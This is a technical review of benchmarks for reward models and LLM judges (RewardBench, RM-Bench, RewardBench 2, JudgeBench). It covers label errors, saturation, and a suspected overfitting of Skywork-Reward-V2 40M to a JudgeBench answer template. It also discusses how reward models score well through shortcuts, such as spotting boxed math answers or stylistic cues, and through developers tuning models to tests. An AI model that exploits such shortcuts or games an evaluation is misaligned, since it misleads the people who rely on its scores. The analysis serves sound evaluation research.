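Zhilin Wang, the first author of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 paper, became suspicious of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models in July 2025 because they beat earlier reward models on every benchmark by wide margins. The strongest was an 8-billion-parameter scalar model known as 40M. It rivaled an OpenAI reasoning model on JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions, even though a scalar model does only about as much computation per answer as it takes to generate one token. Skywork hadn't released the training data, so Wang couldn't search it for items copied from the benchmarks.

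Zhilin Wang instead tested whether the models had learned a template. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items are multiple-choice questions that all end by telling the model to write the letter of its answer five times in a row, as in KKKKK, once it has one. The repetition makes the answer easy for a program to extract but has no bearing on whether it is correct. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, which still gave the chosen letter elsewhere. Wang then scored five Skywork models again.

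| Model | Original | Without the instruction | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M model's score dropped more than twice as much as any other model's and fell below that of the most closely related model. Zhilin Wang concludes that the 40M model had overfitted to JudgeBench's template, possibly because of contamination.

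The drops of about 5 points need a different explanation. Skywork released the data for the version 0.1 model in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench came out, so that model can't have trained on the benchmark. The repeated letters most likely help any reward model by making the final answer easy to see. The evidence against the 40M model is therefore only the amount by which its 13.6-point drop exceeds the others.

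That difference is small in absolute terms. Each item counts for 0.65 points, so the 40M model got 21 fewer items right and the related model got 7 fewer. If the two changes are independent, the gap of 14 items is less than three standard errors, and the evidence would be weaker still if some verdicts changed from wrong to right. Zhilin Wang also tried only one template, on one part of one benchmark.

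It is also unclear how the model could have learned the template. According to Liu and colleagues, the 40M model trained on the same 26 million pairs as its sibling model, plus discarded pairs that their pipeline restored with the labels reversed. They also report removing any training sample that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. The instruction about repeating the letter is longer than 13 words, so the filter should have caught every exact copy. Either the filter didn't work as described, the model learned from a reworded version, or the extra drop has nothing to do with JudgeBench's wording, and nobody outside Skywork can tell which without the data.

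Zhilin Wang suggests that the base model might also have contributed, since the Llama-based model did better than one built on the newer Qwen3 8B with the same preference data. Wang gives gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench (another benchmark for reward models) and 10 on JudgeBench, but these appear to involve the 40M model, which had more data. The two models trained on the same 26 million pairs differ by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. Meta might have trained Llama on some of the questions, as Lambert suspected in the Magpie case, or Llama might just be a better starting point for reward models.

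Zhilin Wang also complained that Skywork hadn't shown that the models were useful for RLHF. A later version of the paper includes RLHF experiments, and policies trained with a V2 model did better than those trained with Skywork's older reward models. However, the experiments used the 40M model's sibling, not the 40M model itself.

### Possible remedies

RewardBench's leaderboard now flags models known to have trained on the overlapping Skywork data. Zhilin Wang points out that this gives developers a reason to keep their data secret, since nobody can flag a model whose data they can't see. Publishing everything invites scrutiny, but researchers who release only a finished model can overfit to a benchmark with little risk of discovery. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", in which sellers of good used cars leave because buyers can't tell their cars from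 bad ones. The proposed short-term remedy is to label every model on a leaderboard as open-source, open-weight or closed, so that readers know whose data they can inspect. The Self-Taught Evaluator would do fairly well under this scheme, because its recipe is public and anyone who reads both papers can see its resemblance to LLMBar.

For the longer term, Zhilin Wang proposes keeping test data private and judging each reward model by using it to train the same policy. Private data would prevent item overlap and make templates harder to learn, but it would not reduce construction overlap if the test's makers used a familiar recipe. Focus is an example, since its prompts were new when RewardBench 2 appeared but its recipe had been public since 2023. A test's makers could reduce construction overlap by producing wrong answers in several unrelated ways and reporting a score for each. Training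 the same policy with each reward model would avoid fixed pairs, but Wang expects it to be very expensive.

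## Saturation of RewardBench and errors in its labels

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the leading models because the gaps between their scores don't exceed the noise. A test with noisy labels could saturate at 68%, even though one with clean labels might still rank models reliably at 97%. For two RewardBench scores in the mid-90s, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points.

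Leading models can have similar scores because they have mastered the skill, because the items are too easy, or because their developers have tuned them to the test. Models that have mastered the skill should also do well on new pairs. If the items are too easy, weak models will get them right too. Tuning raises scores on one test more than on similar ones.

### Top scores from 2024 to 2026

Some of the saturation was deliberate, because Lambert and colleagues designed certain subsets so that many reward models would score nearly 100%. They also designed subsets on which the best language models scored only 60 to 70%.

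| Date | Judge | Score on four sections |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (launch) | GPT-4, January 2024 version | 85.9 |
| June 2024 | Nvidia's 340B reward model | 92.0 |
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 |
| December 2024 | INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 96.4 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M version | 97.8 |

The GPT-4 row is a judge that already existed at launch, not necessarily the best one. All the later rows are scalar models that their developers released. (Skywork also had an unreleased model at 96.8 in 2024.)

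Before Skywork-Reward-V2, the best released models scored 95.1, 95.0 and 94.3 on RewardBench, too close together to rank with confidence. Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the benchmark's top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. The Nvidia paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, May 2025) called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for recent top models, partly because scores had passed 95%.

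The score of 97.8 two months later reopened a gap of 2.7 points, and no higher score seems to have appeared since. New judges in 2026 often score lower. The best judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 92.0. It has 8 billion parameters and reasons only when its confidence is low.

The Self-Taught Evaluator's RewardBench score of 88.3 was close to the top in August 2024 but is now unremarkable. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, 22 of the 26 RewardBench scores are higher, including the 89.9 of a scalar model with 1 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge scored 87.5 even when it answered with a single token and no reasoning.

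### An audit of the labels

The most detailed check of RewardBench's labels comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Sander Land also worked on RewardBench 2. The two researchers gave seven benchmarks to 114 models, ranging from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the strongest available, and looked for items on which better models agreed with the label less often. They used a formula from educational testing:

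$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here P is the probability that model m agrees with the label on item i, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. σ rises from 0 to 1, so a very weak model agrees with the label at rate c and a very strong one at rate d. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged the item if the second fit was better, meaning that agreement with the label fell as ability rose.

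| Section | Items tested | Dropped as uninformative | Labels flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 280 | 84 | 26 | 9.3% |
| Chat Hard | 443 | 31 | 41 | 9.3% |
| Safety | 583 | 185 | 15 | 2.6% |
| Reasoning | 1,346 | 226 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Total | 2,652 | 526 | 86 | 3.2% |

On nearly all the dropped items, every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one. The dropped items make up a fifth of the items tested and almost a third of those in Chat and Safety, so easy items account for part of the saturation. Further evidence comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025), in which reward models trained from 40 chatbots with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters all scored about 90 to 95% in Chat.

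Many of the flagged labels come from rules that picked the better answer regardless of content. In one Chat Hard pair from LLMBar's Neighbor subset, the user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The chosen answer recommends a smooth surface and a compatible material. The rejected answer, probably written for a question about warping, suggests glue stick, a warmer bed and a brim around the print, which is much better advice for the original problem. The Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs can be mislabeled in the same way. A judge could learn from such pairs to prefer a vague answer, and RewardBench would sometimes count that preference as correct.

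Other errors come from GPT-4's ratings. Land and Bikel flagged 8 of 45 items (18%) in MT-Bench Hard, compared with 4 to 7% in the LLMBar subsets. In one flagged item, the chosen answer on Japanese business etiquette claims that women are expected to lead meetings. The rejected answer is shorter and doesn't make that error. In one Safety item, the chosen answer refuses to draft a legal notice about a shared fence.

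To check the method, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read the models' arguments for and against each label. Across the seven benchmarks, it judged 81% of the flagged labels wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the others. Land and Bikel also read the most strongly flagged items themselves, including 54 from RewardBench.

These checks are better for finding errors than for counting them. GPT-5.4 may share biases with the 114 models, and strong models sometimes choose the same plausible wrong answer. The method flagged 6 of 165 expert-written science questions whose labels Land and Bikel treat as correct. They also count 45 MT-Bench Hard items, but the published benchmark has 37, so a few flagged pairs may not affect any model's score.

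The number of errors found also depends on how strict the auditor is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a different dataset, the test portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Among 450 suspicious pairs, one model confirmed 191 label errors. At least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. No human review of every RewardBench label appears to have been published since the original one, so the true error rate remains uncertain.

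### The ceiling for an honest judge

Suppose a judge always recognizes the better answer. It loses every item with a wrong label and, on average, half the items where neither answer is better. If section s has a share w of wrong labels and a share t of toss-ups, the judge's expected score is

$$\text{Ceiling} = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\left(w_s + \frac{t_s}{2}\right)\right)$$

If all 86 flagged labels are wrong and the rest are right, the ceiling is 94.6. It is this low because the flagged labels are concentrated in Chat and Chat Hard, which have few items but make up half the score. If every item counted equally, the ceiling would be 96.8.

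If only 81% of the flagged labels in each section are bad, the ceiling is 95.7 when the bad ones are all wrong and 97.8 when they are all toss-ups. Errors among the unflagged labels would lower these figures by up to 3 points. A ceiling of 95 or 96 is a reasonable guess, but anything from 93 to 98 is possible.

A judge can score above the ceiling only by agreeing with wrong labels or by matching the labels on toss-ups by luck. If the ceiling is 95.7, wrong labels account for 4.3 points. To score 97.8, a judge that got every correctly labeled item right would have to agree with about half of the wrong labels. A judge that missed 1% of the correctly labeled items would have to agree with about 70%.

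Skywork-Reward-V2 seems to agree with wrong labels unusually often. Land and Bikel found that its 8-billion-parameter Llama version, apparently the one that scored 96.4 on RewardBench, agreed with 78% of the bad labels they detected on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. If those rates hold on RewardBench, agreeing with bad labels only as often as its peers would lower its score by about 1.7 points, to 94.7. Land and Bikel suggest that its developers may have accidentally trained it on benchmark data or may have optimized it for these benchmarks. They can't tell which without the training data.

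But a score above the ceiling doesn't prove either. The Self-Taught Evaluator's seed, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 97.6 in Chat, so it missed only about 9 of 358 items. If all 26 flagged Chat items count toward the score, its choices must have matched at least 17 of their labels. Llama came out a month after RewardBench and is unlikely to have been tuned to it. More plausibly, it shared a bias with the labels. In Chat, the chosen answer usually comes from the stronger model, and that answer is sometimes longer and more confident but wrong. A better judge could therefore score slightly lower in Chat, so the self-taught judge's 1-point drop there is little cause for concern.

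### Evidence of tuning

Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 for existing reward models and for models they had trained themselves without tuning them to either benchmark. They found that the two scores agreed less closely for the existing models, and they see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had optimized for the first benchmark.

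The difference could also have an innocent cause. A correlation shrinks when the models cover a narrower range of scores, and developers mostly publish their good models. If the correlation is r in a varied group, then in a group whose scores have u times the spread it becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Halving the spread of scores would reduce a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72, even without any tuning. Malik and colleagues' models are also more alike because they used the same training code and two main data sources. The comparison is suggestive but would be more convincing between groups with the same range of scores.

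Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that high scores on RewardBench overstate progress. Across 31 open reward models, as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks didn't consistently rise. Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 scored 93.1 on RewardBench, compared with 86.7 for GPT-4o. On the six other benchmarks in the comparison, GPT-4o averaged 67.7 and the Skywork model 65.1. This reversal could be due to tuning for RewardBench or to RewardBench testing a narrow range of skills.

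Reward models' sensitivity to small changes in wording is also evidence against the mastery explanation. *reWordBench* (2025), a study from Meta, reports that leading reward models lose substantial accuracy when the inputs change in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, with some falling well below 50%. In one example, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scores 94.3 on RewardBench, reverses its preference after a change of a few words. A model that had mastered the skill wouldn't do this. The reversal doesn't show that the model was tuned to the benchmark, however, since a reward model may be equally fragile on other text.

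According to the *HelpSteer3-Preference* paper, the chosen solutions in the math items put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer". A reward model could learn to score well on these items by looking for the box, without checking any mathematics, and math accounts for an eighth of the overall score. The Self-Taught Evaluator probably didn't benefit much from this, given its score of 81.0 in Reasoning.

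### Does RewardBench favor models trained on GPT-4's preferences?

In March 2026, Wu and colleagues repeated the criticism that RewardBench favors reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. They attribute this to the boxed answers, but they report no test of that explanation, and the boxes have no obvious connection with GPT-4's preferences. They may have conflated two criticisms from the Nvidia paper, in which Wang and colleagues treat the boxes as a separate problem and base the GPT-4 criticism on GPT-4 having determined the labels of some Chat Hard items. For this they cite *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), earlier work from Nvidia. Nvidia also has some stake in the matter because it publishes human-labeled alternatives to GPT-4's data.

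Some of the labels do depend on GPT-4, but the effect in Chat Hard is probably small. Only the 37 MT-Bench items there have labels based on GPT-4's ratings. The January 2024 GPT-4 matched 31 of them, and a judge that matched all 37 would score only 0.3 points higher overall. GPT-4 also rated 68 pairs in Chat and wrote the chosen answers in another 100, but nearly every judge gets most of those right. In 139 LLMBar items, ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer, so a judge that preferred their style would be at a disadvantage.

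If the bias exists, it should work against the Self-Taught Evaluator, whose training labels didn't come from GPT-4. Its lead over GPT-4 would then be slightly understated.

### Measuring improvement on a saturated test

Defenders of a self-taught judge can argue that it improved on its seed model even if saturation makes the top judges hard to compare. This argument is good if the seed scores well below the ceiling in sections where the items still separate judges, and if the gain is much larger than the noise. The training pairs also must not share the test's quirks, or the judge may have learned only those.

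The Self-Taught Evaluator meets the first two conditions. Its score rose from 76.1 to 88.3, which closed 56% of the gap to a ceiling of 97.8, or 66% of the gap to a ceiling of 94.6. The seed model had plenty of room to improve in Chat Hard and Safety, where scores rose by 25 and 22 points. Wrong labels can't account for gains that large, because Land and Bikel flagged only 9% of the labels in Chat Hard and 3% in Safety. The resemblance between the evaluator's training pairs and LLMBar's remains a problem in Chat Hard, but it would be a problem on an unsaturated test too.

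RewardBench becomes less useful for measuring improvement as seed models get better. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 82.2 before any training as a judge, and EvalPlanner, built on Llama 3.1 70B, reached 93.9. That is a clear improvement, but it leaves little room below the likely ceiling. J1 scored 93.3, and the 0.6-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so the scores don't establish whether EvalPlanner is better. If a seed model already scored 94, even a large improvement in its judgment might not show up in its score.

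## Harder tests: RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

The top scores on RewardBench are already close to the maximum, and a judge can get many of its pairs right through shortcuts, such as recognizing the style of a stronger model. RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench each remove some of these shortcuts. Self-taught judges' scores clearly improve on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Some don't improve on JudgeBench, where the same strong model wrote both answers and one of them is wrong. Nobody appears to have published a RewardBench 2 score for the Self-Taught Evaluator, EvalPlanner or J1.

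### RM-Bench: subtle errors in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write nearly all the answers, both right and wrong, and varies their style separately from their content. This is meant to keep reward models from relying on a stronger model's style.

RM-Bench produced the errors differently in each domain. For Chat, it used a long prompt full of examples to get GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people then checked both versions. For Math and Code, it sampled several GPT-4o answers to the same problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The Safety pairs are less subtle, because one answer refuses the request and the other complies. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, with 129 in Chat, 441 in Safety, 529 in Math and 228 in Code.

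In one example, the right answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". A scalar reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

Each answer exists in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The grid below shows them with invented scores in brackets.

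| | Wrong, short (4.4) | Wrong, detailed (4.5) | Wrong, formatted (5.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short (4.6) | win | win | loss |
| Right, detailed (5.1) | win | win | loss |
| Right, formatted (5.2) | win | win | loss |

Normal accuracy covers the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style, and is 2 out of 3 here. Easy accuracy covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer is more elaborate, and is 3 out of 3. Hard accuracy covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and is 1 out of 3. The average is 6 out of 9, or 67%. The overall score weights the four domains equally.

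Guessing scores 50% on all three measures. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles were the same, would also average 50%, but it would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. A model that scores below 50% on hard may therefore still be able to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it gives more weight to style than to content. Models that favor shorter answers do better on hard than on easy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, scored 57.5% on easy and 69.4% on hard.

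The best reward model in the 2024 paper was Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 70.1, with 89.0 on easy, 74.7 on normal and 46.6 on hard. Its hard scores in math and code were only about 30. Without safety, where it scored 95.7, its average would be 61.5.

The best judges now typically score well above 50% on hard. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to reason at length before giving a verdict, and the best scored 76.7 on hard and 83.9 overall. Scalar models improved less at first. INF-ORM, which led RewardBench in December 2024, scored 44.8 on hard in the same comparison.

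RM-Bench shares RewardBench's reliance on familiar prompts. Malik and colleagues describe it as drawing on the same prompt pool, and many of its prompts come from AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack and XSTest. Its answers are new, so a judge that had memorized RewardBench's preference labels would gain little, but the judge might still have seen the prompts.

### RewardBench 2: one right answer among four

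Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from previously unreleased prompts. They also lowered the expected score from guessing to 25% in five of its six domains, where each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors, some of them deliberate | two language models must agree |
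| Precise instruction following | 160 | they break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | a program tests the rule |
| Math | 183 | wrong result | majority vote among model answers, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | they comply with a request that they should refuse | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a person |
| Focus | 495 | they answer an altered prompt | people checked the method, not every item |
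| Ties | 102 | wrong answers to a question with several right ones | a person |

Some of these choices deal with problems that affected RewardBench's labels. In precise instruction following, for instance, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a poor answer that obeyed the rule might be compared with an excellent one that broke it, and it would be unclear which was better. Malik and colleagues also dropped rules that damaged the answers too much, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. In Factuality, they found that errors models make naturally are harder to detect than errors models make on request, but they included both kinds to have more items.

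Ties tests whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that gave "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "violet" 2.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.9 would meet the first condition but fail the second, because the gap of 0.3 between "violet" and "brown" is smaller than the spread of 0.8 between "red" and "violet". In RLHF, such scores would push a policy harder toward "red" than away from "brown".

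The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. LLM judges need a different procedure because they don't produce scalar scores. Malik and colleagues asked each judge to pick the best of the four answers, and to rate each answer on its own from 1 to 10. A judge got partial credit if the right answer tied for the highest rating. They reported each judge's better result from the two methods, which gives LLM judges a small advantage over scalar models.

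### Converting between formats

Scores on pairs and scores on sets of four look alike but can't be compared directly. To win a four-answer item, a scalar model has to rank the right answer above three wrong ones. If it wins each comparison with probability p and its errors are independent, its expected score is

$$p^3 = 0.9^3 = 0.729 \quad \text{for } p = 0.9$$

A model with 90% pairwise accuracy would therefore score about 73% on RewardBench 2.

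The errors aren't independent, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer. If a model underrates that answer, it may lose several of them at once. Random guessing, for example, scores 25%, whereas independent errors would give 0.5³, or 12.5%. If each answer's score contains its own bell-shaped random error, 90% pairwise accuracy corresponds to about 78% on sets of four. At that pairwise accuracy, the score on sets of four must lie between 70%, if no two errors fall on the same item, and 90%, if all three errors always occur together.

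The format explains part of the drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. INF-ORM scores 95.1 on the first and 76.5 on the second. If comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 95.1% would become 86.0% on sets of four, so roughly half of the drop could come from the format and the rest from harder items. This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks cover different skills and score Ties differently.

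Some researchers split RewardBench 2's items into pairs, which produces scores in the 90s. *R-Align* (2026), for example, reported 92 to 93% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those figures would correspond to about 78 to 84% on the original format. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, scored 79.5 in Malik and colleagues' own test, so the newer models' lead may be smaller than it looks from the pairwise scores.

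### JudgeBench: right and wrong answers to hard questions

The labels in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) depend on correctness, not preference. The paper argues that crowdworkers are unreliable on difficult questions, where they may pick the longer or more plausible answer. It also says that RewardBench's reasoning items had become too easy, with the best model already at 97%.

JudgeBench takes hard questions with known answers and samples several responses to each from GPT-4o. It keeps only the questions that GPT-4o answers correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, and pairs a right response with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both, their style gives little indication of which is right. GPT-4o-mini then checks the responses so that a correct answer isn't marked wrong because of its format. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on logical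 reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding.

An LLM judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score 0%. A scalar model gives the same verdict in either order, so guessing would score 50%.

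Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the baseline for every judge. They describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing. That is too harsh unless a random guesser would keep the same answer after the swap. The scoring rule also makes it hard to compare LLM judges with the scalar models, which scored 59 to 64%.

The relation between the two kinds of accuracy is simple if the judge always gives a verdict. Let A₁ and A₂ be its accuracy in the two orders, and F the share of pairs that it gets right in only one of them. The share it gets right in both is

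$$C = \frac{A_1 + A_2 - F}{2}$$

On JudgeBench, J1's 70-billion-parameter version scores 68.9% with the two responses in one order and 72.6% with them in the other, an average of 70.8%. Its official score is 60.0%, because about a fifth of its verdicts depend on the order.

The prompt and the amount of reasoning also affect scores considerably. GPT-4o's score rose to 56.6% when Tan and colleagues had it write its own answer before judging. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high setting.

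JudgeBench is small, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.7 points, and the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 3.8 points. *J4R* (2025), a paper on training judges to reason, notes that JudgeBench's four categories cover only part of the reasoning that judges need.

### Top scores since 2024

| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | General-purpose model as judge |
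|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 96.0, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M version | 88.6, DeepSeek-R1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 86.5, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M version | 79.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| JudgeBench | 83.4, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M version | 80.9, o3-mini (high) |

All these results are from 2025, and the Skywork figures come from the model's developers. The 40M version lost nearly 14 points on JudgeBench's knowledge items when a formatting instruction was removed, so its lead may be partly due to overfitting. The version trained without the restored pairs has the top score in Malik and colleagues' table, at 84.1.

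The strongest models of late 2026 would probably beat the general-purpose scores in the table. Tan and colleagues found that models judge answers on JudgeBench about as accurately as they solve the same questions, and newer models solve such questions far more often than o3-mini did. Even in 2025, it was mainly judges that didn't reason at length that had more room to improve on the harder tests than on RewardBench. Precise instruction following was an exception, where the best score in Malik and colleagues' table was 66.3.

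### How the self-taught judges did

Wang and colleagues tested the original Self-Taught Evaluator only on RewardBench, MT-Bench and HelpSteer2. RM-Bench and JudgeBench came out two months later. Saha and colleagues then tested the released version, built on Llama 3.1, alongside EvalPlanner. Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1. The table shows the seed model's score to the left of each arrow and the trained judge's score to the right.

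| Judge | Seed model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, original | Llama 3 70B | 75.4 → 88.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, released | Llama 3.1 70B | 84.0 → 90.0 | 64.9 → 73.6 | 50.3 → 48.3 |
| EvalPlanner | Llama 3.1 70B | 84.0 → 93.9 | 64.9 → 80.0 | 50.3 → 50.9 |
| EvalPlanner | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4 → 93.8 | 69.5 → 82.1 | 48.6 → 56.6 |
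| J1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4 → 93.3 | 69.5 → 82.7 | 48.6 → 60.0 |
| EvalPlanner | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 → 83.0 | 54.0 → 68.1 | 32.3 → 30.2 |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 → 85.7 | 54.0 → 73.4 | 32.3 → 42.0 |

(The 75.4 for Llama 3 70B includes the prior sets, and would be 76.1 without them. Saha and colleagues use the leaderboard's 84.0 for Llama 3.1 70B, where Wang and colleagues had measured 82.2.)

The gains on RM-Bench, 9 to 19 points, are too large to be due to chance. The standard error of a score is at most about 1.5 points, even if all nine comparisons for a prompt always come out the same way. In every row with an RM-Bench result, the judge gained more points there than on RewardBench, though it also had more errors to correct. Training removed 25 to 43% of the seed's errors on RM-Bench and 38 to 62% on RewardBench.

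These results also weaken the suspicion that self-taught judges learned only to recognize off-topic answers. RM-Bench's wrong answers address the right question, and neither EvalPlanner nor J1 used the benchmark to choose the final model. But both trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, and RM-Bench's math pairs are of the same kind and draw on the same dataset. Neither paper reports RM-Bench results by domain, so we don't know how much this overlap affected their scores. The Self-Taught Evaluator's main recipe didn't include such pairs, so its smaller gain is better evidence of a general improvement.

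### An outside test of the Self-Taught Evaluator

Chen and colleagues, who don't work at Meta, include the released evaluator and its seed in their comparison. They put the evaluator's gain on RM-Bench at 6.0 points instead of 8.7.

| RM-Bench | Seed | Self-Taught Evaluator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.3 | 73.4 | +9.1 |
| Math | 67.3 | 65.7 | −1.6 |
| Code | 47.5 | 56.3 | +8.8 |
| Safety | 83.0 | 90.4 | +7.4 |
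| Easy | 74.7 | 80.2 | +5.5 |
| Normal | 67.8 | 74.5 | +6.7 |
| Hard | 54.1 | 59.7 | +5.6 |
| Average | 65.5 | 71.5 | +6.0 |

The gain in Chat is the most informative, because the wrong answers there contain factual errors rather than answering a different question. But Chat has only 129 prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The lack of improvement in math fits the original evaluator's weak Reasoning score on RewardBench.

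Training raised easy and hard accuracy by the same amount, leaving the gap between them at about 20 points, so the evaluator became more accurate but remained just as susceptible to style. Saha and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 5.6 points for the seed model and 3.5 for the evaluator. The two groups may have used different prompts, and style bias evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

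Saha and colleagues' scoring on RM-Bench is also unclear. They say they counted a verdict as right only if the judge was right in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues copy the same numbers into their table but describe them as accuracy in a single random order, the rule they used for J1. If Saha and colleagues' description is correct, EvalPlanner's 82.1 is a better result than J1's 82.7, since requiring both orders can only lower a score. Plain accuracy seems more likely, because the seed's 64.9 is close to the 65.5 in Chen and colleagues' test, and the stricter rule usually lowers a judge's score by 10 points or more. If the numbers are plain accuracy, EvalPlanner and J1 are effectively tied on RM-Bench.

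### Why JudgeBench is different

The Self-Taught Evaluator got 169 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right, seven fewer than its seed. It gained four pairs in reasoning but lost two in knowledge, four in math and five in coding. The net loss is well within the noise, but there is no sign of an improvement like the one on RewardBench. The EvalPlanner model built on the same seed got two more pairs right than the seed.

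The likely reason is that a judge has to work out the answer to a hard question before it can tell which response is right. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6% and 64.3%. The two scores differ more within categories, since models tend to be better at judging math than solving it, and worse at judging code than solving coding problems. Training on off-topic answers can teach a model to compare responses with the question, but it probably doesn't teach it much chemistry or competition math.

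Human-labeled data may have been more useful here. Saha and colleagues also tested Skywork's 70-billion-parameter LLM judge, which was trained from the same Llama 3.1 seed model as the Self-Taught Evaluator, but with human labels as well as synthetic pairs. The two scored about the same on RM-Bench, with 74.1 for Skywork's judge and 73.6 for the Self-Taught Evaluator. On JudgeBench, Skywork's judge scored 57.1, which was 8.8 points higher, or a bit over two standard errors. Skywork's data was also larger and more varied, so the human labels aren't necessarily the cause.

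J1 shows that a judge can improve on JudgeBench without new human preference labels. Its 70-billion-parameter version got 40 more pairs right than its seed, a gain of 11.4 points, or three standard errors. Whitehouse and colleagues observed that during reinforcement learning, J1 learned to write its own reference answer and recheck the responses against it, which is the skill needed for JudgeBench. Long reasoning alone isn't enough, since DeepSeek's R1-Distill, a reasoning model built on a Llama model of the same size, scored 46.0 on JudgeBench, slightly below J1's seed.

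The 8-billion-parameter J1's gain of 9.7 points comes mostly from consistency. Its seed got 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other, averaging 54.9%. J1 got 63.1% and 51.4%, averaging 57.3%. Its single-order accuracy therefore rose by only 2.4 points, and the rest of the gain came from fewer contradictory verdicts. A consistent judge is more useful, but becoming more consistent is different from recognizing more wrong answers. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report the 70-billion-parameter seed's accuracy by order, so the same calculation isn't possible for the larger J1.

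The judging format made an even larger difference. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter J1 to score each answer separately, using the same preference pairs. It scored 57.7 on JudgeBench, compared with 42.0 for the version that sees both answers together. Separate scores can't depend on the order of the answers, and the model gave both answers the same score in only 8% of pairs. Its seed model scored 46.3 when prompted the same way, so training still added 11.4 points.

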